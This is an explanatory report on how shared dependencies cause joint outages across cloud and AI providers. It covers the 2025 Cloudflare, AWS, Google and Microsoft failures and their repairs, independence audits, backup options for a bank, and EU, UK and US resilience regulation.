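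Microsoft's Gandalf system monitors Azure software releases for signs of trouble. For control-plane releases, *Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) reports 94.9% precision (the share of alarms that were correct) and 99.8% recall (the share of bad releases it caught). But such a system can stop a release only if symptoms appear in time. In October 2025, for example, Azure Front Door's servers crashed after faulty data had passed every check.

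A server that cannot read a new configuration can keep using the previous one. For a bot filter, settings from an hour ago work nearly as well as new ones, but an identity service with old data might let a dismissed employee log in. The saved copy can also be faulty, as Front Door's was, which is a good reason to keep several older versions and practise restoring them.

Retry limits stop a short fault from growing into a long overload. In Pandey and Singh's solution, a program waits roughly 1, 2, 4 and then 8 seconds between attempts, up to 30 seconds. It adds a random delay of up to a second so that programs do not all retry at once. A customer can also cap retries at, say, 10% of its normal requests. Its load then cannot exceed 1.1 times the normal level, whereas three retries per request can raise it to four times. Providers cannot rely on every customer to limit retries, so they also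 need to reject excess requests early.

### Repairs after the 2025 outages

Cloudflare has given the fullest public account of its repairs in *Code Orange*, which describes a programme that the company finished in spring 2026. A system called Snapstone now releases configuration changes gradually, monitors for errors and reverses bad changes automatically. If a server cannot read new bot-detection data, it uses the old data, or lets traffic through if it has none.

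Cloudflare also divided Workers, the platform that runs customers' programs, into separate copies for different groups of customers. Updates reach free customers first, so a faulty update should affect only a small share of them before the system reverses it. To avoid losing access to its own tools in an outage, the company created backup login routes for 18 important services and practised using them with more than 200 staff. OpenAI had planned similar emergency access after its December 2024 outage.

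Cloudflare believes these measures would have prevented both of its global outages in late 2025. This is plausible, because both began with a change that reached the whole network before anyone could see its effects. But the company says only that "most" configuration changes now go out gradually, and it is still extending the separate copies to other systems. Snapstone is also a new shared component, so a fault in it could delay urgent changes across many products.

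Google announced after its June 2025 outage that Service Control would fail open if one of its checks broke. Failing open would probably have kept many of Google Cloud's customers online during the outage. It is reasonable for quotas, since a customer who exceeds one for an hour does limited harm, but it would be dangerous for permissions because strangers could reach private data. Google did not specify how it would treat the two. The company also promised to copy global data in stages, put new code behind feature flags and add random delays to retries.

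AWS turned off the faulty DNS automation worldwide and said it would fix the race condition before turning it back on. It also promised to limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove after failed health checks, to test how EC2's server-management system recovers, and to slow incoming work when queues grow.

Microsoft reported that it had changed Front Door so that servers finish processing a configuration before the protection system marks it as safe. It also planned to try new configurations in an isolated process first and to make servers restart faster.

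Neither Google nor AWS appears to have published a completion report like Cloudflare's, and the status of Microsoft's longer-term work is unclear. Microsoft and Google later had incidents involving related weaknesses in other systems. In September 2026, a health check at Azure kept restarting overloaded machines, and in October, control systems in Google's London region kept sending requests to equipment that had lost power. These incidents suggest that repairing one control system leaves others exposed, though they do not show that either company broke its promises.

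### Auditing independence

A customer needs to know what its suppliers share before it can choose a remedy. Dependencies cause many failures even inside one company. In Huawei's cloud, badly designed dependencies between services were the most common cause, according to *AID* (2021). Dependencies between companies can also be hidden because contracts are private. *Icebergs in the Clouds* (2012) describes an application whose owner rents from two providers for safety without knowing that both rent from a third.

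An auditor lists each provider's dependencies, builds a fault tree from them and looks for minimal cut sets with only one event to find any component that both providers share.

Zhai, Chen and colleagues automated this process in *Heading Off Correlated Failures through Independence-as-a-Service* (2014). Their software uses existing tools to identify network routes, hardware parts and software packages, then builds the tree. Finding every minimal cut set in a large data centre can take days, so they also offer a faster method. It randomly marks each component as working or failed, checks whether the whole service would fail and, if so, records the failed components. It repeats these steps up to millions of times.

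Zhai (2015), in *A Flexible Architecture for Structural Reliability Auditing to the Clouds*, tested an exact method and a random sampling method for finding minimal cut sets in a simulated data centre with 4,176 devices. A million rounds of sampling found 92% of the sets in 90 minutes, while the exact method took more than 17 hours.

Zhai also modelled the layout of a real data centre and checked 190 ways to place two copies of a service in different racks. Only 27 had no unexpected shared component, so an operator choosing at random would have had a 14% chance of avoiding one. In a small laboratory cloud, the audit found that management software had put both copies of a storage service on the same server.

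Rival cloud providers are unlikely to show each other their lists of components, so Zhai and colleagues added a private version of the audit. Each provider encrypts its list and passes it to the others, which encrypt it again with their own keys. The order of the keys does not affect the result, so identical components get identical codes. The providers can then count how many components they share without learning which ones. With three providers and 100,000 components each, the calculation took about 200 seconds.

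The similarity score for two clouds is the number of components they share divided by the number of different components they use between them. Suppose cloud A uses one internet provider and two power sources, and cloud B uses the same power sources but another internet provider. They share two of four components, so their score is 0.5. Two clouds that share no components have a score of zero.

A low score can still mislead because every component has equal weight. If two clouds each list 1,000 components and share only a power line, they score about 0.0005, yet losing that line could stop both. Cloud providers could also leave components off their lists to look more independent. Zhai suggests making them keep signed records for an inspector to check. Even the providers may not know about some dependencies, such as the routes of buried cables.

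Audits also go out of date. *Preventing Correlated Failures through Snap-Audits* (2017) notes that a check before launch misses problems introduced by later updates. It proposes CloudCanary, a system that audits each important change instead. Earlier audits were too slow for frequent updates, so Zhai, Chen and colleagues developed CloudCanary further in *Check before You Change* (2020) and tested it on records from working systems. An audit like this could have warned Cloudflare's engineers when Workers KV came to depend on a single outside supplier.

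No AI company appears to have published an independence audit. A customer can do a simpler one by checking both providers' supplier lists and past status notices, and asking which CDN, login service, cloud regions and sites they use. The answers may be incomplete, but finding even one shared component is useful before signing a second contract.

### Open-weight models as a fallback

Anyone can download an *open-weight* model and run it on their own machines. A local model can work without an outside CDN, cloud or login service, and a rival company's users cannot overload it. It still needs the owner's power and network, and it may use the same type of chip and driver as the main provider.

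The loss of quality can be small, because the best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. But running one of these models probably takes several expensive GPUs, and a smaller model that fits on modest hardware would be further behind. The owner also has to supply safety filters, security updates and staff who can repair the system at night.

Renting an open-weight model from a hosting company is easier, but the host may use the same cloud or CDN as the main provider. A business could also use one open-weight model for everything, running it through a host for normal work and on its own machines as a backup. Keeping the same model after a switch should avoid most of the handoff problems.

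### A bank's choice

In this example, where all figures are assumptions, a bank's AI assistant receives 1,000 customer questions an hour. Its main provider is down 1% of the time, or 87.6 hours a year. A second provider would be equally reliable and would resolve 78% of questions, and the beta factor for the two providers would be 10%. A weaker model on the bank's own machines would resolve 60%. It would share no faults with either provider, but would be down 2% of the time because the bank has fewer engineers than they do.

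| Backup | Hours a year without AI | Questions resolved during the main provider's outages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.6 | 0 |
| Second provider | 9.5 | About 61,000 |
| Local model | 1.8 | About 52,000 |
| Both | 0.2 | About 67,000 |

The second provider resolves more questions, but the local model leaves the bank without AI for much less time. If most questions are about opening hours or fees, the bank should probably prefer the second provider. A fraud service that must always respond may be better off with the weaker local model, if it is accurate enough for that task.

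If overload made the second provider reject more than about 15% of the bank's requests during these outages, the local model would resolve more questions overall. The bank should therefore ask what capacity its contract with that provider guarantees when a major rival is down.

Having both backups is best but may not be worth the money. Suppose the local model costs $300,000 a year. A bank that already has a second provider would gain about 9.3 hours of service from it, at roughly $32,000 an hour. Choosing a second provider that shares fewer suppliers with the first might be cheaper. If that halved the beta factor to 5%, the time without either provider would fall from 9.5 hours to 5.2.

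The bank also needs a reduced service that uses no AI. Customers can block a lost card through a simple online form, and staff can handle urgent fraud reports by phone while routine questions wait. Staff need to practise running this service, and the form and phone system should not depend on the CDN or login service that the AI assistant uses.

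## AI services as critical infrastructure

Governments generally treat a system as *critical infrastructure* if losing it would seriously harm public safety, the economy or essential services. Whether AI services qualify depends more on how much work would stop without them than on how many people use them. For example, a bank loses less in an AI outage if it can still block lost cards and take fraud reports.

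### How much would stop

Finance has some of the best data, because regulators survey the firms they supervise. The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) counts an AI service as critical if its failure could significantly impair a firm's viability, its critical operations or its ability to meet key legal obligations. The board, which coordinates the work of financial authorities internationally, found that firms apparently made only limited use of generative AI in critical functions.

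A 2024 survey of British firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) found that outside suppliers provided 33% of the firms' AI uses, up from 17% in 2022. Foundation models, the large pre-trained models behind services such as ChatGPT and Claude, accounted for 17% of all uses. Firms rated 12% of these foundation-model uses as highly material, which is only about 2% of all AI uses. The firms judged importance for themselves, and a count of uses gives a minor tool the same weight as a bank's main fraud system.

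A widely used AI tool is not necessarily critical. More than 90% of the Swiss financial firms that used AI in 2024 used generative chatbots from AI companies, but an employee who uses a chatbot to summarise a report can usually read the report if the chatbot is unavailable.

By June 2026 adoption had sped up, according to a Financial Stability Board consultation paper. Banks were rapidly building AI into fraud detection, credit risk and document handling, but were more cautious about using it for core financial decisions. Some of these systems use older kinds of machine learning, which a bank can run on its own machines, so an outage at OpenAI would not necessarily stop them.

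In a US government survey, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI within their electronic health records in 2024, usually from the company that supplied the records system. Such software might estimate which patients are likely to deteriorate. A failure at a chatbot company may not affect this software, and if the software does fail, nurses can still examine patients. Losing the records system itself would be much more serious.

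US federal agencies reported more than 1,700 uses of AI in December 2024 and classed 227 of them as affecting people's rights or safety. That classification is based on the harm a bad decision could do rather than the effects of an outage. An agency could suspend some of those 227 uses for a day without much trouble, while an outage of a tool outside that group might leave thousands of letters unanswered.

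A manual substitute can also lack enough capacity. The June 2026 paper describes a medium-sized bank that cut the time to process small-business loan proposals from more than a day to 15 minutes by drafting them with generative AI. If those times measured staff work and a day meant eight hours, a team just large enough for the new process could prepare only about 3% as many proposals by hand. The true share is probably higher, since some of the original processing time was likely spent waiting. Loan applicants can wait through a four-hour outage, but a long one would create a backlog that the team could not clear manually.

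Staff may also lose the skills they need for manual work. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) reports that the board's final guidance, published in October, names this as a risk.

### What past outages cost

Parametrix, which insures companies against cloud failures, and CyberCube, which models cyber risk for insurers, have estimated the losses from two of the largest recent outages. Their figures differ mainly because they count different things.

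| Outage | Estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | $5.4 billion (Parametrix) | Direct losses of Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft |
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | $400 million to $1.5 billion (CyberCube) | Insured losses worldwide |
| AWS, October 2025 | $500 million to $650 million (Parametrix) | Direct losses of US companies |
| AWS, October 2025 | $38 million to $581 million (CyberCube) | Insured losses |

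The AWS outage probably cost less than the CrowdStrike outage because customers' systems came back when AWS recovered, whereas staff had to repair many of the computers that CrowdStrike's update crashed. Insured losses are smaller than direct losses partly because many policies pay only for interruptions that last longer than a waiting period, often 8 to 12 hours. Claude's outage on 3 September 2026 lasted less than three hours, so insurers could pay almost nothing for an outage of that length even if businesses lost a good deal.

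None of these estimates covers the loss of several AI services at once. Scaling them up would be unreliable, because a company that loses its servers usually has to stop more of its work than one that loses a chatbot. A rough estimate would need four quantities:

Loss = tasks affected × value of each task × share that nobody does another way × share of those that nobody does later

Suppose an outage interrupts 10,000 routine documents worth $5 each and 1,000 fraud checks worth $20 each. Staff write half the documents by hand during the outage and finish 90% of the rest the next day, so the loss on documents is $2,500. They can do only a tenth of the fraud checks by hand, and the rest are useless once the payments have gone through, so the loss on fraud checks is $18,000. Fraud checks therefore account for about 88% of the total loss, although they are only about 9% of the interrupted tasks.

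A joint outage increases the share of work left undone. If a business can move 80% of its work to a second AI provider when the first fails, only 20% is left undone. If both providers fail and the business has no other substitute, all of its work stops and the hourly loss is five times as large.

### European law

Most of the relevant laws apply to infrastructure suppliers or to particular industries, so they often do not cover OpenAI and Anthropic, even when they cover the companies these two rent from.

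| Law or regime | Whom it covers | Main duties | OpenAI and Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA (EU) | Financial firms and their critical technology suppliers | Incident reports, resilience tests, registers of suppliers | Not on the first list of critical suppliers |
| NIS2 (EU) | Cloud, data-centre, CDN and DNS companies, among others | Security measures and incident reports | Not a named category |
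| AI Act (EU) | Makers of high-risk AI systems and of the most powerful general models | Reports of serious incidents | Covered, but few outages would qualify |
| Critical third parties (UK) | Suppliers that the Treasury designates | Tests, self-assessments, incident reports | Not among the first four |
| Bank incident rule (US) | Banks and companies that perform certain services for them | Notice of serious disruptions | Depends on the service |

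The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to the EU's financial firms since January 2025. A firm must send its first report of a major technology incident within four hours of classifying it as major, and no later than 24 hours after noticing it. The largest firms must let testers simulate a cyberattack on their live systems at least every three years.

Financial firms must keep registers of their technology contracts, and EU regulators used these to look for suppliers that many firms share. The regulators considered each supplier's systemic importance, its role in critical functions and how easily customers could replace it, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). On 18 November 2025 they named 19 companies, including AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft, Reuters reported in *Amazon, Google named by EU among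 'critical' tech providers for finance industry* (2025). The first list did not include Cloudflare or any company that mainly develops AI models. PwC Legal expected further rounds of designations.

The regulators can now question these suppliers, inspect their sites, and fine any that refuse to provide information. They also issue recommendations, which a supplier may decline to follow if it explains why. These powers let regulators learn more about AWS or Microsoft than any single bank could. They would learn much less about a fault inside Anthropic, unless enough financial firms came to depend on it for regulators to add it to the list.

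NIS2, a 2022 EU directive, covers more of the path a request takes, including cloud, data-centre, CDN and DNS companies. These companies must give a first warning of a significant incident within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report after a month. The directive does not list AI developers, though a regulator might argue that an AI company's API is a cloud service.

Under the EU's detailed rules for NIS2, a CDN must report an incident as significant if its service is completely unavailable for more than 30 minutes, or if service is limited for more than an hour for more than 5% of its EU users or more than a million of them, whichever is fewer. Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025 clearly exceeded the second threshold. Its outage of 5 December was too short to meet either, though a large enough financial loss could still have made it reportable.

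The AI Act defines a serious incident by the harm it causes: death or serious injury, breaches of fundamental rights, serious damage to property or the environment, or "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure. An outage that ends after a few hours is rarely irreversible. A Claude outage in which thousands of programmers lost a morning of work probably would not qualify, but the failure of a hospital's AI system might if a patient died as a result.

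This duty applies to makers of high-risk systems, such as those that help run power grids. The Act set August 2026 as the start of most high-risk rules, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Makers of the most powerful general models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents since August 2025.

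A looser definition would produce so many reports that regulators would struggle to find the few that mattered. For example, OECD's *Global ChatGPT Outage Disrupts Service Worldwide*, an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, classes a July 2026 ChatGPT outage as disruption to critical infrastructure based on just over 250 complaints.

### British and American law

Britain named AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle as its first critical third parties on 10 July 2026. The Bank of England and two other regulators began overseeing them three days later. According to the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*, the regulators can gather information, assess resilience and make rules for these companies. Tech Monitor reports that the companies must test their resilience, assess themselves regularly and report major incidents.

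The UK named its first critical third parties after the cloud outage of October 2025 and a parliamentary report on AI in finance the following January, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*. Despite the report's focus on AI, all four companies on the list are cloud providers. The Treasury can add any number of others at any time.

The British regime covers only the services that matter to the whole financial system. If many banks used Claude through AWS, regulators could decide that this AWS service was systemic and examine it, but they would have no such power over the same model on Anthropic's own API. A bank might therefore prefer the AWS route, even though the two routes could depend on some of the same machines.

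A fault in one supplier can cross borders, so British regulators signed an agreement with their EU counterparts in January 2026 to coordinate oversight, according to Insurance Journal's *UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU* (2026).

Britain designated data centres as critical national infrastructure in September 2024. The designation gives operators more government help in preparing for and handling emergencies, but creates few duties by itself. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025, would regulate data centres of at least 1 megawatt (10 megawatts if they serve only their owner) and require operators to report significant incidents within 24 hours. Neither measure covers data centres in other countries, even if many British customers depend on them.

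The closest US equivalent to DORA's oversight is the Bank Service Company Act of 1962, a narrower law that lets regulators examine companies that perform certain services for banks. Under a rule that took effect in 2022, such a company must warn its bank customers as soon as possible about a computer incident that has disrupted those services, or is likely to, for four hours or more. The rule covers accidental failures as well as attacks. Claude's errors on 3 September would have been too brief to require a warning, even if the rule had applied.

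A separate 2022 law requires operators of critical infrastructure to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours, but the duty depends on detailed rules that the federal cybersecurity agency had put off until 2026. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to report "critical safety incidents". These include theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model, if either leads to injury or death, but not ordinary outages.

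### What financial regulators say about shared AI suppliers

Central banks have warned for several years about dependence on a few AI suppliers. The European Central Bank wrote in 2024 that this dependence could increase operational risk and make some suppliers too big to fail. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee said the danger is greatest when firms cannot move quickly to another supplier.

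The Financial Stability Board divides the generative AI supply chain into five layers: chips, computing infrastructure (mainly clouds), training data, pre-trained models and applications. It considers chips the most concentrated layer. In the British survey, the top three model providers accounted for 44% of the model providers that firms named in 2024, up from 18% two years earlier. The top three cloud providers accounted for about three quarters of the cloud providers named. A bank that switches model providers may therefore still use the same cloud.

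The layers are also merging, as cloud companies design chips and sell models that run best on their own infrastructure. This can make AI cheaper and faster for customers, but makes it harder for them to replace one layer without the others.

Regulators know much less about how easily firms could switch AI suppliers. When the board surveyed its members in early 2025, it received 28 replies, one from an international organisation and the rest from authorities in 19 jurisdictions. Many authorities had asked firms whether they used outside AI suppliers, but few had asked which uses were critical, and there was little sign that any had examined substitutes in depth. Their surveys generally did not include the AI suppliers.

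To fill these gaps, the board suggests that authorities measure how long it takes and how much it costs to switch suppliers, how many critical services depend on each supplier, and what share of the financial system's assets belongs to firms that rely on outside AI for critical operations. The last measure is the most relevant to a joint failure, because losing a shared supplier could endanger the economy if it disrupted ten of the largest banks, but would be only a nuisance if it disrupted ten small lenders.

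The Financial Stability Board's 2026 guidance for financial firms puts more emphasis on how to deal with shared suppliers. Firms that use outside AI for important purposes should have an exit plan, such as switching to another supplier or doing the work manually, and should consider joint exercises with their suppliers. The board's consultation paper also suggests asking suppliers how they have tested their ability to cope with a severe shortage of hardware or energy. According to DIGIT, the final version gave more attention to third-party risks, but all 12 practices remain voluntary.

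Backup plans that make sense individually may not make the whole system safe. If 50 banks all choose Claude as the backup for ChatGPT, together they could overload Claude on the day they need it. The Cyber Risk Institute made the general point in its response to the consultation that practices at individual institutions may not fully address risks to the whole system. Only someone who can see all 50 plans, most likely a regulator, can find the overlap.

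Regulators also worry about risks other than shared AI suppliers, and may consider some of them larger. In an August letter to G20 finance ministers, Andrew Bailey, chair of the Financial Stability Board, called for resilience among critical suppliers but put more emphasis on how advanced AI could affect cyber risk (Financial Stability Board, 2026).

### The dispute over concentration

Critics of concentration point to outages like the one on 20 October 2025, when a fault in one AWS region disrupted services around the world. Defenders reply that the alternative, thousands of small server rooms with fewer engineers and less backup equipment each, would fail more often but attract less attention. The Financial Stability Board accepts part of both arguments. Well-resourced suppliers can improve a firm's resilience, and a firm that uses too many suppliers may struggle to manage them.

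Both sides can be right because one measures average downtime and the other measures simultaneous outages. Suppose 100 firms each use a different small provider, and each provider is down 1% of the time, independently of the others. On average, one firm is down at any moment. If all 100 firms move to one large provider that is down only 0.1% of the time, the average number of firms down falls to 0.1, but all 100 are down together for 8.8 hours a year.

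If harm is proportional to the number of firms that are down, the move cuts it by 90%. But harm may grow faster than that number. When one bank's payments fail, its customers can often use another bank or borrow from a friend, but neither works if payments fail at every bank. A simple way to represent this is to square the number of firms that are down at each moment and average the result over the year.

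| Arrangement for 100 firms | Downtime per firm, per year | Time with all 100 down, per year | Average of the squared number down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 small providers | 87.6 hours | Practically none | 2.0 |
| One large provider | 8.8 hours | 8.8 hours | 10.0 |
| Four large providers, independent | 8.8 hours | Practically none | 2.5 |
| Four large providers, beta factor 10% | 8.8 hours | 53 minutes | 3.3 |

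By this measure, moving every firm to one large provider makes the outcome five times worse, even though each firm has less downtime. Four large providers give most of the benefit of both arrangements, as long as they rarely fail together. If a shared CDN caused all their failures, the result would be the same as with one provider.

Squaring is an arbitrary choice, and a different rule would shift the balance. A regulator who cares about total lost working hours should accept more concentration than one who fears a day without payments. This may explain why firms and regulators disagree. A firm experiences only its own downtime, and moving to the large provider reduces it.

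The assumption that large providers fail less often also needs better evidence. Availability is better documented for the largest clouds than for the smaller providers and private server rooms they replaced. Among AI companies, size has not guaranteed reliability, as the records of ChatGPT and Claude show.

### Mandatory disclosure of dependencies

Contracts can require an AI company to reveal what it depends on, but a small business has little power to negotiate with OpenAI, and even a large bank may learn only the names of direct suppliers. A legal duty to disclose these dependencies would give every customer the same information. It would also let regulators combine the disclosures and find a supplier that hundreds of firms depend on without knowing it.

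Some rules already require companies to disclose their suppliers to regulators in confidence. DORA's registers include the subcontractors behind important services. British rules give critical third parties a year from designation to map the people, technology and suppliers that support their systemic services, so the first four maps are due by July 2027. Regulators can use these maps, but a hospital or software company choosing a backup model cannot see them.

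A useful disclosure would have to state what each supplier does, roughly how much of the service depends on it, and whether the service can run without it. A list of suppliers' names would not be enough, as Cloudflare's hidden dependence on Google showed. The disclosure would also have to be current, since companies can change suppliers between annual filings.

The most serious objection is that a public map of the buildings and cables behind every major AI service would help a saboteur choose the site or cable whose loss would do the most damage. But a regulator could keep the maps private and tell a customer whether two providers share a site without revealing where it is. The regulator's database would then become an attractive target, so it would need strong protection.

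AI companies could also object that supplier details are trade secrets. Rivals could use them to estimate a company's capacity and costs, or to outbid it for the same data centre. The Financial Stability Board's consultation paper accepts that AI suppliers need to keep some commercially sensitive information private. It recommends outside audits and standard documents that describe a model's data, purpose and limits. These help a bank judge whether a model suits a task, but they do not normally show which cloud region or power line the model depends on.

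The paper suggests that if a supplier will not provide enough information, banks should test its product more, use it only for less important work or decline to use it. Testing before purchase can show whether a model gives good answers, but it would not reveal that the model shares a substation with its backup.

Cost is a better argument for narrowing disclosure than for dropping it. A large supplier may depend on thousands of products, most of which could fail without anyone noticing, and its suppliers' own suppliers change constantly. The GFMA (2026), which represents large financial firms, asked the Financial Stability Board to base its AI guidance on general principles and not let examples of good practice become prescriptive rules. The request covered AI guidance as a whole, but the concern applies to disclosure too, because a long form could be expensive to complete and still omit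 the one dependency that matters.

A narrow reporting duty would avoid much of that cost. Large AI companies could report to a regulator only those outside suppliers and sites whose failure would stop a major service, and update the list when it changed. Customers could then ask whether two named services share any entry on their lists and, if so, look for a different backup. The duty would still miss dependencies the companies do not know about.

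Disclosure also does little for a customer with no alternatives. The Financial Stability Board notes that many firms choose between the leading models and no generative AI at all, because building their own would cost too much. If customers learned through disclosure that every leading model depended on the same CDN, they could not escape the risk by changing provider.

### National control and competition

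Several governments want to reduce their dependence on foreign technology companies. On 3 June 2026 the European Commission proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act, which aims to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. It would also give public bodies criteria for judging whether a cloud service is protected enough from foreign control, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *European Commission Publishes Proposal for Act to Reduce Reliance on Foreign Cloud* (2026). The proposal becomes law only if the European Parliament and the Council of the EU agree on a text.

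The Commission's main concern is political. Virkkunen (2026), the vice-president responsible, told Parliament that the act would address risks from the EU's reliance on other countries. If a foreign government ordered its cloud companies to stop serving Europe, all their European customers could lose service at the same time. A European cloud would protect against that common cause of failure.

European ownership would protect much less against an accidental outage than against a deliberate one. A European provider might still use Nvidia's chips, Cloudflare's network or the same open-source software as an American cloud. Ownership also has no direct effect on power lines, so a French and an American company in the same building can lose electricity together.

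The extra data centres could do more than the rules on control to prevent joint failures, as long as the centres had their own power and network connections and AI companies kept some of the new capacity free.

Rules on foreign control could even increase concentration if only a few providers qualified and all public bodies had to use them. Raconteur's *EU Cloud and AI Development Act* warns that institutions might end up with certified providers that cannot handle demanding AI work. European providers would start from a weak position, since their share of their home cloud market fell from 26% to 10% between 2017 and 2020. A hospital that moved from a reliable foreign cloud to a less reliable European one would have more outages, though fewer would coincide with outages at hospitals that stayed on the foreign cloud.

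Competition policy can help if it makes switching providers easier. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, requires cloud companies to remove obstacles to moving data and services elsewhere, and will ban most switching charges from January 2027. These rules make it cheaper to set up a second supplier in advance, but they won't help a business during an outage, since moving a large system takes weeks or months.

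Creating more competitors is less certain to help. Ten new AI companies that all rented from AWS would give customers more choice of models but no protection against an AWS failure. Splitting a cloud company in two would have the same weakness if both halves shared a login system and data centres. To reduce joint failures, a regulator would have to require separate control systems and sites as well as separate owners, and customers would probably pay more for the duplicate equipment.
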